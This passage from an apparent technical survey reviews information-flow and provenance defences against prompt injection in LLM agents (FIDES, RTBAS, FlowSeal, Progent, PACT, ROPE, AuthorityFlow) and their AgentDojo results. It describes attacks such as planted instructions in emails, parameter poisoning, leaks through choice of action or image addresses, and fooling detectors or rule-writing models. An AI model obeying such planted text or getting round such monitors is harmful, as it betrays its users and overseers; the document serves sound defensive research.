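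For such tasks the planner needs some information about the untrusted text, and FIDES limits how much it gets. The planner can restrict the quarantined model's answer to a fixed type, such as yes or no, and the program that runs the model prevents any other output. For example, the planner can have the quarantined model check whether the emails contain a meeting request. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the details into a variable that goes straight to the calendar tool.

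A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. A choice from a list of $k$ options carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, so choosing between scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding an email carries at most about 1.6. Free text has no such limit. FIDES records the type in the label and orders types by capacity, from yes-or-no answers to list choices to text. A policy can then allow an untrusted yes-or-no answer where it would block an untrusted sentence. This is a form of endorsement, which means deliberately raising the trust given to data.

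An attacker can hardly fit a new instruction into a one-bit answer, but may succeed just by changing that answer. If the question is whether the emails show that the finance director has approved a payment, the attacker only needs a false yes. The developer has to make sure that every permitted answer leads to an acceptable action, however few bits the answer contains.

The information in yes-or-no answers also accumulates. Twenty of them can distinguish about a million cases, enough to reveal a six-digit code. But joining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, which doesn't show how many questions were asked. A policy engine would need a separate counter to enforce a limit. Costa and colleagues note that their loop could easily keep the history of a run for rules of this kind. They left typed answers out of the version they benchmarked because few of the benchmark's tasks needed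 them.

Narisetty and colleagues regard tasks that require an agent to take a consequential action based on untrusted text as the deepest open problem in this area. The usual solution is to ask the user to approve the action, but an attacker can deceive the user, and users tire of repeated requests. No one has yet given a principled account of which of these tasks an agent can do securely.

### The guarantee: explicit secrecy

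People used taint trackers for years without an exact definition of what the trackers guarantee. Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues proposed one in *Explicit Secrecy* and proved that the core algorithms of several popular trackers satisfy it. Costa and colleagues adapted the definition to agents.

Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be two possible states of all the data that the tools can reach, and write $d_1 =_L d_2$ if they agree on everything public. They may differ in any secret. Now take a particular path through a run, meaning a particular series of steps, and let $g$ be the function that describes what those steps do to the data. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every path $g$ that it can take starting from $d_1$,

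$$d_1 =_L d_2 \ \Rightarrow \ g(d_1) =_L g(d_2)$$

The same steps, run on data that differs only in its secrets, must produce the same public output. Copying a salary file into a public folder fails this test because the folder's contents then depend on the salaries, but copying a public notice there passes.

Costa and colleagues state that their labelled loop can enforce this property. They give the definitions and a lemma on how successive steps combine, but don't write out a proof for it, though the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Whatever a tool writes gets a label at least as restrictive as the labels of everything the tool may have read. If the policy refuses every call that would put secret-labelled data in a public place, then each permitted step, and therefore any series of them, changes public data using only public data.

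The formal definition is weaker than the mechanism in one respect: it treats each tool call's arguments as fixed. Suppose the agent reads a private email into its conversation and then pastes the text into a public post. The function $g$ for this path writes the same text whatever the mailbox contains, so the public result never varies and the path passes the test. The policy engine would still block the post, because the pasted text has the email's label. To cover this case, the definition would have to count the conversation as part of the data.

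The definition also compares the effects of one path at a time, so it doesn't cover what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of path. Suppose a planner reads a secret, whether a merger will go ahead, and uses it to choose which of two public documents to post, each stored in a variable. The confidentiality rule checks what a message contains, and the document is labeled public, so the rule allows the post. Each path satisfies explicit secrecy, but anyone who knows how the agent chooses can tell from the document whether the merger will go ahead.

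Non-interference, a stronger property, rules this out. It requires that if two starting states differ only in their secrets, the complete runs look the same to an outsider, whichever paths the agent takes. A policy engine could get closer to it by also checking the label on the choice of tool. But a call that the agent decides not to make can reveal just as much, as in Fenton's program, and it has no label to check.

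Costa and colleagues argue that enforcing non-interference would essentially bar an agent from calling any tool that may write somewhere public once a tool may have read something secret. An assistant that had opened one confidential email could not book a public meeting room or reply to a customer for the rest of the run, even about something unrelated. Since most office work mixes reading private information with taking actions others can see, this would rule out most of what people want agents for. *We are Family*, by Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld, describes the same trade-off in ordinary software. Full information-flow control gives formal guarantees but has had limited practical impact, while lightweight tainting helps find bugs but lacks formal assurance.

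### Does the guarantee cover hijacking?

Explicit secrecy is about leaks, but prompt injection is mainly an integrity problem. Costa and colleagues conclude that taint tracking can enforce "explicit secrecy and integrity", but they formally define only secrecy. The obvious counterpart for integrity replaces "public" with "trusted": if two states differ only in untrusted data, running the same steps from each must produce the same trusted data. This would stop an agent from copying an outsider's text into a trusted record.

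The integrity counterpart would do little against the attack on the Project X run, though. The planted line works by changing which call the model makes, and the counterpart, like the original secrecy property, ignores how the path was chosen. Secrecy can tolerate the small leak this allows, but an integrity check that ignores the choice of path would miss the hijacking.

The integrity rule in FIDES is stronger than this counterpart because it also checks the label on the choice of tool. That label covers everything the model had read when it chose. If the label is trusted, the prompt contained no untrusted text, so none could have led the model to make the call. The protection against hijacking therefore comes from this rule and the way labels pass through the model, and doesn't depend on the secrecy property.

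If an agent keeps all untrusted text in variables and never inspects them, its plan has a property close to non-interference. When two mailboxes differ only in the wording of untrusted emails, the planner receives `#read_emails_0` in both cases, so its prompts are identical. A model that always gives the same output for the same prompt will then request the same calls in the same order, with the same trusted arguments. The emails can change only the hidden text in the variables. Costa and colleagues don't state this as a theorem, but it follows from how their planner builds its prompts. Each yes-or-no answer that the planner inspects weakens the property, because it lets the emails select between two plans.

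The rule doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish its work. With the plain planner, an outsider can make every later consequential call fail by getting an untrusted email into the conversation, whatever its wording. The rule also doesn't prevent the model's own mistakes. Sabelfeld and Myers point out that integrity differs from secrecy here, because a system can damage its own data without any outside influence.

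### What the guarantee depends on

All of this depends on the initial labels being correct. The policy engine does not verify them, so a wrong label at the source makes every later check wrong in the same direction. Narisetty and colleagues call the assignment of these labels the trusted base of the approach, and found it under-specified in every system they surveyed. They also note that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted.

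Some labels are guesses. Costa and colleagues infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients, though someone may have shared it more widely. They also mention that a system could relabel a document from untrusted to trusted after a detector finds no injection in it, but they warn against relying too heavily on this. If an attacker fools the detector, the malicious document is labeled trusted, so the guarantee for that document is only as reliable as the detector.

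FIDES also treats the user's message as trusted and public by default. If a user pastes a paragraph from a web page into the request, the paragraph gets the user's own authority, and a policy engine can't distinguish it from the rest of the message. A developer can assign it a different label, but only if the program can identify which part the user pasted. The public label can also be wrong, for example if the user types a password.

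The formal model also treats the language model as deterministic, although deployed models usually generate text with some randomness. It leaves out timing and the size of network messages, which an attacker may be able to observe. Sabelfeld and Myers list timing and shifts in the probability of visible outputs among the channels that can leak secrets, and they stress that a system protects secrets only relative to what its attackers can observe.

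Finally, every route by which data enters or leaves has to pass through the monitor. For this reason, TaintDroid had to stop apps from loading their own low-level code, which would have bypassed the tracking. It also lost a label whenever data left the phone and came back in a server's reply. In an agent, the weak point is the list of what each tool may read and write. That list is short for a calendar tool, but a tool that runs arbitrary commands may read or write almost anything its account can reach. A complete list for such a tool would give nearly every result the most restrictive label, and a shorter list might miss the file that carries the attack.

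Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless and check only tool calls, though their loop can check replies too. A developer would need that check if the chat window automatically loads images from addresses in the reply, because the model could then send out private data by putting it in an address, without calling a tool. An agent's log of blocked calls also needs its own label, because it can leak secrets. Denning warned that a program could deliberately break the rules a certain number of times to pass a secret to someone who can read the record of violations.

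## Benchmark tests that block actions by the trust of the context

Even with a guarantee about labels, a company still needs to know how much work its agents will get done and whether anybody can write rules that fit real tasks. Researchers have mostly studied these questions with AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work with planted attacks.

### How AgentDojo works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four environments: an office workspace with email, a calendar and a cloud drive; the workplace messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and an online bank. Its 97 user tasks include paying a bill stored in a file and inviting a colleague to Slack using the email address on her website. Its injection tasks are an attacker's goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account or booking the most expensive hotel in Paris.

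The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment. It hides the attacker's instructions in data that an outsider could plausibly have written and that the agent reads while doing the user's task. The first version had 27 injection tasks and 629 pairs. The version Costa and colleagues used for FIDES has 36 injection tasks.

Each task comes with a short piece of code that checks the agent's reply and the state of the environment after the run to determine whether the user (or the attacker) got what they wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge, because text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. When they published the benchmark, the best models solved less than two-thirds of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks against the best agents succeeded in less than a quarter of the pairs of user and attacker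 tasks. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task as well.

### Attacks against FIDES

FIDES labels its data and keeps untrusted text in variables that the planner doesn't see. Costa and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and averaged their results over five runs. They used one strong stock attack, which assumes the attacker knows which tools the agent has. Against a plain agent with no policy checks, 152 injections succeeded. They describe this as almost all of the attacks, but 152 is at most about a quarter, since even the smaller first version of AgentDojo has 629 pairs of user tasks and injections.

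Without policy checks, FIDES let 21 injections through. Its planner may open a variable when a task seems to need the contents, and nothing then stops it from following any instructions they contain. A much simpler defence, in which the model discards the tools it won't need before it reads any data, let 20 through.

With the policy checks on, no injections succeeded against either FIDES or the plain agent, so the policy is enough to explain why none succeeded. The variables are meant to let the agent get more work done under that policy.

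### The cost in finished tasks

The table shows the percentage of user tasks that each agent completed when it was not under attack. The last two columns are simple averages over the four environments, and the final column is for o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average, GPT-4o | Average, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no policy | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 | 84.0 |
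| Plain, with policy | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 | 44.4 |
| FIDES, no policy | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 | 77.6 |
| FIDES, with policy | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 | 60.8 |

With GPT-4o, the policy halved the plain agent's score, from about 84% to 42%, because an agent that has read anything untrusted can then take few consequential actions. FIDES completed 50% under the same policy. Travel is the exception, because many travel tasks need only tools that the policy allows in an untrusted conversation, as long as no unauthorised person receives the data. The plain agent's score therefore did not fall there, while GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. AgentDojo has twice as many workspace tasks as travel tasks, so counting every task equally changes the three averages to 82%, 41% and 52%.

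With the policy on, FIDES scored about 50% both with and without attacks. Attacks lowered the undefended agent's score from 84% to 72%, which narrowed the gap between the two.

The paper's introduction reports that hiding information from the planner reduces task completion by only 6.3%, but that figure is for o1, which handled the variables much better than GPT-4o. The same comparison with GPT-4o gives a loss of 23.7 points. Both figures are for agents with the policy checks off, so neither measures the loss under the security guarantee, which requires the checks. With the checks on, FIDES's task completion rate was about 34 points lower than the undefended agent's with GPT-4o, and about 23 points lower with o1.

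A better model can't recover all of this loss. Costa and colleagues sorted the tasks by whether the right actions depend on untrusted data. Under their policy, a perfect model should be able to finish all the data-independent tasks. These make up 95% of the workspace tasks and 90% of the travel tasks, but only about 56% in banking and 57% in Slack, for an average of 75%. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the integrity rule is meant to prevent.

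The scores are also less precise than the decimals suggest. A variant of FIDES that can never look inside a variable should fail every travel task, yet it completed 43% of them with GPT-4o and 2% with o1. The paper attributes these successes to lenient scoring, tasks where the right answer is to do nothing, and lucky guesses. In one banking task, for example, the agent had to find the price of a New Year's gift, and it guessed correctly by picking the only payment dated January 1, though it couldn't read what the payment was for.

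### What the zero leaves out

AgentDojo has no trust labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks targets it. This gives a clean test of the rule, because every attack starts out with the correct label. But it skips deciding which fields to distrust, which may be the hardest part of using such a system. A company can't know which fields attackers will use next year, so it would have to guess from the structure of its data, and would probably miss some fields and mark others needlessly.

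The policy was also looser than it could have been, because for most consequential tools it checked only whether the decision to call the tool was trusted and ignored the labels on the arguments. For example, if the task is to pay a bill stored in a file, FIDES can have the quarantined model extract the account number and pass it to the payment tool in a variable. The policy would then allow the payment even if somebody had altered the number in the file.

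Finally, the count of zero successful injections is a corrected figure. By AgentDojo's own scoring, three injections succeeded against FIDES with the policy on, and 14 against the variant that never opens variables. Costa and colleagues inspected the disputed successes by hand. In some, the policy had blocked a forbidden call, but AgentDojo counts the agent's request itself as a success. In others, the policy allowed what the attacker wanted, such as a calendar event with no guests. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which reruns FIDES's policy with GPT-4o, handles blocked requests with a second score that ignores an attack if the policy denied all of its identifiable calls.

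The remaining attacks only changed what the agent wrote, for example by making it recommend a certain destination. The paper doesn't count these as injections, because the agent's plan stayed the same and no private data leaked. The recommendation keeps its untrusted label, which an interface could display. Still, a user who follows it has been manipulated, and could lose more if the question were about a medicine or a supplier.

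### Asking the user when the labels can't decide

A blocked task can still go ahead if a person approves the call. In *RTBAS*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an agent that can ask for this approval. Before each step, a screener guesses which parts of the conversation the next output will depend on. The program joins the labels of those parts and blanks out everything with a more restrictive label than the joined one. The model then chooses its next call based on what is left. The agent asks the user to approve that call only if the policy forbids it under the joined label.

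In the Project X run, suppose the agent is about to look up the manager's address. If the screener marks only the user's request as relevant to this step, the outsider's email is removed from the prompt and the call counts as trusted. When the agent gets to the summary, the screener should mark the emails as relevant. They then stay in the prompt, so the call counts as untrusted and the user has to approve it.

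Zhong and colleagues tried two screeners. One is a second language model, and the other is a small classifier that uses attention scores from an open model, which estimate how strongly each part of the prompt affected the output. A screener can be wrong without breaking the rule, because any untrusted text it wrongly dismisses is removed from the prompt. A mistake either leads the system to ask the user an unnecessary question or leaves the model without information it needed. An attacker may still be able to influence which of these happens, since the screener reads the hostile text.

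With GPT-4o on AgentDojo's original 629 pairs, the agent stopped every attack that violated its policy. One workspace case was not tracked because the possible injection was in text labelled as the user's own. Under attack, the agent lost less than 1% of utility with the language-model screener and 3% with the classifier. Without attacks, the losses were 10% and 7.4%. Results were much worse on Slack, where tasks often have the agent read an outside website and act on it. Completion there fell to 22% with the language-model screener and 33% with the classifier.

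The test had no simulated user and skipped blocked calls. By approving such calls, a real user could have saved some of the failed tasks, but could also have let an attack through. On the banking tasks, the language-model screener roughly doubled the number of tokens and the running time, which rose from 4.4 to 9.7 seconds.

Zhong and colleagues also wrote 37 tasks about shopping, payments and flights in which the agent might accidentally pass on private data. An agent that asks the user before every call asked needlessly in 11 of them. RTBAS asked needlessly in 3 with the language-model screener and 6 with the classifier. With either one, it failed to ask in 4 tasks where it should have. Because the program masks private data that the screener screens out, failing to ask should usually leave the task unfinished rather than leak the data.

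Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that the number of approvals is a better measure of how useful labels are. Many real agents already ask for approval before consequential actions. Earlier papers, including the one on FIDES, compared a labelled agent that gets no approvals with an undefended agent whose every action goes ahead, which made labels appear to have only drawbacks. Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, gave all the agents the same level of protection and had a user approve whatever the agent couldn't clear by itself.

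With OpenAI's o3-mini, a plain agent that must ask before every consequential action completed 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks without asking. Adding labels and policy checks raised this to 35.5%, and FIDES reached 50.1%. Prudentia, a new version of FIDES whose planner receives the labels and the policy, reached 59.1%.

Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of data once, instead of approving each call that follows from it. If an email contains a to-do list of ten items, the user answers one question instead of ten. But a user who overlooks a hostile line in the email has then approved every later call that depends on it. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals over all the tasks it completed, compared with 37 for FIDES, but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

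All these figures assume that the user approves every legitimate call and refuses every malicious one. Users who are asked less often should be less likely to tire and approve calls without thinking, but none of these tests measured how well real people answer.

Kolluri and colleagues also report that Prudentia blocked every attack in WASP, a benchmark in which agents use simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, and never needed an approval. Attacks diverted the plain agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and the model. But the user tasks were close to the best case for this design, because they were only to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither requires the planner to read what other people have written.

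### Leaks without an injection

An outsider may be able to get private data from an agent without hijacking it. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) studied agents that hold one person's private records and handle requests from other people. Their attackers only made requests that looked like routine shared work. The strictest-looking defence they tested was a prompt that told the agent to check identities and obtain consent before sharing anything. Under three new attacks, agents with that prompt leaked between 44% and 76% of the sensitive items. Some agents wrote the records into a shared document, and others revealed through their edits which entries in a document were true.

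FlowSeal, the defence introduced in the same paper, labels records by owner, using information that the email or document system already has. Ordinary code intercepts every tool call and tracks which protected records the agent has read. It lets the agent write freely to approved recipients but blocks any write to banned ones. For any other recipient, it sends the relevant records and the proposed text to a separate model, which only classifies the text as safe or blocked.

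FlowSeal reduced leaks in the three attacks to between 0.5% and 2.3%. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless requests, close to the 75.9% achieved with the best of five prompt-based defences. These tests used DeepSeek-V3.2, and one of the attacks gave similar results with two other models.

FIDES uses fixed rules to make the final decision on a call, but FlowSeal uses a language model whenever the recipient is unknown. Shim and colleagues prove that protected data can't reach an unauthorised recipient unless this model makes a mistake. When they replaced the model with a rule that allowed everything, leaks in one attack rose from 0.5% to 24.9%. When they replaced it with a rule that blocked everything, leaks stayed low but the agent completed none of the harmless requests, partly because the simulated owners ignored requests for consent.

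The interception is mandatory, but FlowSeal also tells the agent how to cooperate with it. Without those instructions, leaks in the same attack rose to 8.8%. Presumably the agent tried to send more private text, and the checker missed some of it.

FlowSeal may also be too cautious. In a test where the owners were willing to consent, agents with FlowSeal delivered the requested records only 33% of the time, compared with 61% to 86% for agents with the prompt-based defences tested. In a smaller trial on real Gmail and Notion accounts, one attack leaked 34.7% of the sensitive items past an existing checker and none past FlowSeal, although the trial counted only word-for-word leaks.

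### Attackers who know the defence

FIDES and RTBAS were tested on attacks that predated them. The FlowSeal team also tested its defence on some new attacks, but had designed those to beat earlier defences. Narisetty and colleagues object that such tests have misled the field before, when twelve other defences looked strong on fixed attacks and most of them then failed more than 90% of the time against attackers who adapted. Debenedetti and colleagues gave a similar warning when they released AgentDojo, writing that it is easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack. They meant other researchers to keep adding new ones.

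The objection is weaker against fixed rules than against detectors. Rewording an email can't change the label the program gave it, so an attacker gains little by searching for better wording when the defense depends only on the rule. But the attacker could look for a field that the company wrongly trusts, or reach the goal through calls that the policy allows. The attacker could also deceive the quarantined model or the person who approves calls. AgentDojo's stock attacks barely test these weaknesses. Narisetty and colleagues propose an evaluation that would include forged labels, attempts to win the user's approval, and leaks through side channels.

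In June 2026 they published a first, much smaller test, on a system called Progent. Progent limits the agent's privileges with rules about which tools it may call and with what arguments, but it doesn't record where an argument came from. A language model writes the rules for each task and can widen them as tool results come in. Progent's developers had reported that it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

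Narisetty and colleagues ran the agent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and repeated the whole test three times. A stock attack succeeded 25.8% of the time against the undefended agent and 4.2% of the time with Progent. They then wrote an attack to trick the model that updates the rules into authorising the malicious call. It succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the stock attack.

This result slightly favours Progent, but the test is weak. The attack may have been poor, and the authors suspect that the changes meant to fool the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. They tried one handwritten attack on eight user tasks from each of three environments, and did not search automatically for a better one. In the workspace environment no attack succeeded even without a defence, so all the evidence comes from banking and Slack. A small model also fails at some of the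 attacker's tasks for lack of skill, which makes any defence look better.

Under the stock attack, Progent reduced the share of completed tasks from 45% to 27%, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls. Because Progent has no provenance labels, the result is at most indirect evidence about systems that have them. Narisetty and colleagues cite results on AgentDojo's fixed attacks for CaMeL, a system that tracks the provenance of values: no injections succeeded within CaMeL's threat model, and it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

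### Results with newer models

GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini are far behind current models. Rerunning the old tests on newer models has limited value, because the stock attacks no longer work on them. *APPA* (2026) left AgentDojo out of its evaluation because frontier models resisted all of the benchmark's injections without any defence, which left no successful attacks for a defence to prevent.

Stronger attacks on the same tasks still work. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) kept AgentDojo's tasks and attacker goals but used its own attacks, which succeeded 50.7% of the time against an undefended GPT-5.5. With the paper's enforcement layer on, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against GPT-5.5 but 47.3% of the time against Grok-4.

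Researchers can also avoid the problem by assuming that the attacker has already hijacked the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserts the attacker's tool call right after the agent's first legitimate call, so the outcome depends on the rules and not on how susceptible the model is to injection. This seems the right way to test a defence that is supposed to hold whatever the model outputs. The paper also compares Progent with its own system on AgentDojo. Both blocked every attack, and under attack the agent with Progent completed about 60% of banking tasks and 88% of workspace tasks.

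Results on other benchmarks are less reassuring. *APPA* tested two versions of FIDES on AgentThreatBench, another set of agent attacks, and under one of the two prompt settings attacks succeeded between 5.0% and 30.8% of the time. It cautions that the comparison depends on configuration and that its FIDES policies didn't express some of the constraints the tasks required. Costa and colleagues chose a policy for each of AgentDojo's tools, and a company would have to do the same for its own tools before it could expect a similar result.

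*INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style control to check shell commands, and tested each on five models. Neither measurably reduced attack success on any model. Progent also reduced completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. The paper limits its conclusion to these adaptations. A shell is probably a hard case for any such control, because a single tool can do almost anything.

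*SPA* (2026) did report no successful attacks in 949 attacked runs on AgentDojo. Its agent plans first, and the plan is then checked against the labels. But only four attacks had succeeded with the label checks off, so the checks had little left to stop. They also lowered the share of completed tasks from 53% to 29%. About 53% of runs ended at a failed check, typically because the plan passed untrusted tool output as an argument to a tool that required trusted input. The policy in the FIDES tests avoided many such refusals because it mostly ignored the labels on arguments, but it would also have let the agent pay the altered bill.

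## Benchmark tests that check where each parameter came from

The policy in the FIDES benchmark tests mostly checked whether the choice of tool was trusted, and ignored the arguments passed to it. SPA checked the arguments, but about half of its runs stopped at a failed check. Several systems from 2026 try to avoid both problems by giving each parameter of a tool call its own rule about where its value may come from.

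### One call, several origins

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. In the correct call, the recipient comes from the user and the body comes from the page, while in a hijacked call both come from the page. A monitor that combines all the parameters' labels into one gets "untrusted" for both calls, so it has to allow both or block both. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to prove that, for some tools, any monitor with one label per tool will either block legitimate work or let an attack through. A monitor with a separate rule for each parameter can tell the two calls apart.

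A label on the whole context is coarser still, because it marks even the boss's address as untrusted once the model has read the page. A per-parameter system therefore must be able to show that the address came from the user.

PACT, the monitor that Fan and colleagues built, gives each parameter a role. Recipients and account numbers are targets, for example, while message bodies are content. Each value $v$ carries a set of contributing sources $\mathcal{O}(v)$ and a trust level $\tau(v)$, and PACT joins both when it combines values. Leaving out a provision for special approvals, PACT allows a call only if every parameter $i$ satisfies

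$$\tau(v_i) \geq \tau_i^{\min} \quad \text{and} \quad \mathcal{O}(v_i) \cap F_i = \varnothing$$

where $\tau_i^{\min}$ is the lowest trust the parameter accepts and $F_i$ lists the sources it may never use. A message body can have a low minimum and a recipient a high one.

Given the correct origins, PACT made no errors on 17 scenarios built around mixed calls. On AgentDojo, it had to infer the roles and origins itself. With the three strongest models in the test, which included GPT-4o-mini, agents using PACT completed 38% to 46% of tasks, compared with 46% to 60% for undefended agents and about 30% for agents using CaMeL. No attack succeeded against PACT with these models, but this is weak evidence because the scores correspond to 27 injection tasks, and the undefended agents resisted 24 to 26 of them.

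On 20 real tools, PACT's automatic pipeline correctly identified the role of 87.1% of parameters but the origin of only 77.4%. The rule is simple to enforce, and most of the difficulty is in finding out where a value came from.

The paper treats FIDES as a monitor of whole calls, which is a little unfair because FIDES too can apply separate rules to the recipient and the body. However, the policy that Costa and colleagues benchmarked made little use of this.

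### Learning normal origins from past runs

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) learns from earlier runs where values normally come from. It adds fields to each tool call in which the model must declare the source of every argument and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. The system uses these declarations to build a graph of how values moved between calls.

A classifier then uses 17 features of the graph to estimate the probability that a call is malicious. These features include the kind of source behind each argument, the tools called earlier, and the number of untrusted retrievals in a row that a value depends on. For example, a value from a web page that the agent found through a link in an email depends on two. The system allows calls with a probability below 0.33 and blocks those at 0.66 or above. For calls in between, it checks the arguments against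 a list of values from earlier legitimate runs. If that check is inconclusive, a language model compares the call with the user's request.

The model that declares where each value came from is the same model that the attacker is trying to hijack. Agent-Sentry therefore searches the untrusted tool results for each value, so that the model can't label an account number from an email as supplied by the user. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that such checks reduce the dependence on the model's declarations but don't remove it.

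Agent-Sentry was tested by replaying 5,380 recorded runs generated for the purpose, so its utility figure of 96.4% is the share of legitimate runs that it allowed. It blocked 96.8% of successful attacks and needed the language model to judge only 3.1% of actions.

The classifier did worse on 670 runs of the original tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark of open-ended tasks in which the agent has to revise its plan as it works. Trained only on the generated runs, it allowed 64.4% of the legitimate runs and blocked 90.9% of the attacks. Users in these benchmarks often tell the agent to get the sensitive value from a file or website, for example by asking it to pay the bill in a text file. The parameters of the legitimate call then have the same pattern of origins as those of a hijacked one.

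A version with hand-written detectors instead of the trained classifier did better. The paper's abstract reports that it allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs and blocked 94.3% of attacks, but Sequeira and colleagues had fitted the rules and the list of known values to those same runs. On held-out runs, it allowed 87.1% of the legitimate ones and blocked 93.2% of the attacks.

With a tuned prompt, the language model alone allowed 98.0% of legitimate runs and blocked 95.4% of attacks on the generated data, about as good as the full system. With an untuned prompt, the rates were 82.0% and 75.5%. Sequeira and colleagues conclude that a language-model judge is too brittle to be the main defence.

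### Setting the permitted origins in advance

In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use no language model in the final check. Before deployment, they make a table of every tool that changes something or sends data out, with the parameters an attacker could use to do harm, and they give each of these parameters a default rule. For each new task, a language model called the router reads the user's request and some account facts, but no tool results, and adjusts the rules.

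A rule may require the value to appear in the user's request. It may also accept values from a sender the user named, or from the user's own records, such as an order history. The router can fix a parameter to one value. For irreversible actions, such as deleting a code repository, the default rule refuses every value unless the request names the target. Some parameters, such as the wording of an email, are unrestricted. In the Project X run, the recipient would have to match the user's request, but the body could contain anything.

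Let $\mathrm{Adm}_t(m)$ be the set of values that rule $m$ accepts at step $t$, and $\pi_r(f,p)$ the rule for parameter $p$ of tool $f$ under request $r$. ROPE allows a state-changing call exactly when

$$x_{t,p} \in \mathrm{Adm}_t(\pi_r(f,p)) \quad \text{for every sensitive parameter } p$$

where $x_{t,p}$ is the value the agent proposes. Ordinary code makes the comparison. A value that must come from a source has to appear there whole, so a request that names `victim-repo` doesn't admit `attacker/victim-repo`.

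The code determines a text's origin from information the platform keeps, such as the verified sender of an email. Anyone may have written part of a web page or file, so ROPE treats the whole page or file as one untrusted block unless the platform can trace all of it to an authenticated author. This applies even to a file the user named.

Ma and colleagues prove that every value in a parameter with a source rule appears in a source the rule accepts, provided that the platform's information is accurate and the table of parameters is complete. For records that the agent can write to, the proof also requires that any value written there has passed a rule at least as strict as the rules that later rely on it. Otherwise, an attacker could get the agent to save an account number as a payee in one step and use it as a trusted record in the next. They also prove that rewording an injection can't change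 the decision on a given value, though it can change which values the agent proposes.

In tests on AgentDyn with four models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B), stock attacks succeeded against ROPE 0.2% to 0.3% of the time, compared with 49.6% against an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent. With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, ROPE completed 36.7% of tasks and the undefended agent completed 46.7%. DRIFT, which checks calls against a plan inferred from the request, was the best of the other defences with low attack success and completed 18.3%.

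The ROPE evaluation also included an automated attacker that rewrote each injection over six rounds against the running defence. Most of the earlier evaluations did not test adaptive attackers. The rewriting had a negligible effect on ROPE, but raised the attack success rate against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5% with Qwen3-235B. Attacks spread over several steps never succeeded against ROPE with any of the three models tested.

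The results depend on a good router. The main tests used Claude Opus 4.8 as the router. When the researchers substituted cheaper models, those models loosened too many rules, which raised attack success to between 1.6% and 5.8%. Forbidding the router to loosen any default stopped every attack in this test, but agents with cheaper routers then completed only 15% to 18% of tasks.

AuthGraph, from *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* by Wang, Li and Tian (2026), also sets its rules before the agent reads anything, but its rules specify which tool must supply each value. For example, if a planted line in a hotel listing tells the agent to book flight `EVIL-123`, the code searches for that number in the flight search results, the only permitted source, and doesn't find it. When this text search fails, though, a language model decides whether the value still matches. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o,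 AuthGraph reduced attack success from 40% to 1% and task completion from 79% to 76%.

### Tracing the facts behind a value

An agent may have to work out a value from several facts. To repay a friend for dinner, it might need to find out which friend paid, how much the user owes and which account to use. A false statement about any of these can corrupt the payment, even though the user asked for a payment and the agent makes no unexpected call. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this parameter poisoning in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*.

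Their defence, AuthorityFlow, uses a language model to trace each important value back to the facts it depends on. For a fact $f$ with evidence $E$, it requires

$$V(f) = S(E,f) \land \mathrm{Auth}(E,f)$$

where $S$ means that the evidence supports the fact and $\mathrm{Auth}$ means that the source may establish that fact in this task. Every fact behind every important parameter must pass. The system sets the permissions before it examines the proposed value, so the value can't influence them. A source can have authority over one fact and none over another. A message from the friend might establish what the dinner was for, for example, without being allowed to change the account number.

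The AuthorityFlow team built 144 pairs of clean and attacked tasks in AgentDojo's environments. The table shows the results for two agent models.

| Agent model | Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 93.1% | 90.3% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | AuthorityFlow | 9.0% | 82.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | CaMeL | 0.7% | 43.8% | 29.2% |
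| GPT-4o | None | 57.6% | 81.9% | 27.8% |
| GPT-4o | AuthorityFlow | 5.6% | 73.6% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4o | CaMeL | 2.1% | 39.6% | 26.4% |

CaMeL stopped more attacks than AuthorityFlow, but AuthorityFlow let agents complete far more tasks when there was no attack. Under attack, agents using AuthorityFlow completed few tasks because a blocked call leaves the user's task unfinished. With an extra step that proposes a corrected value and repeats the check, they completed about 60% of attacked tasks, and the attack success rate stayed the same.

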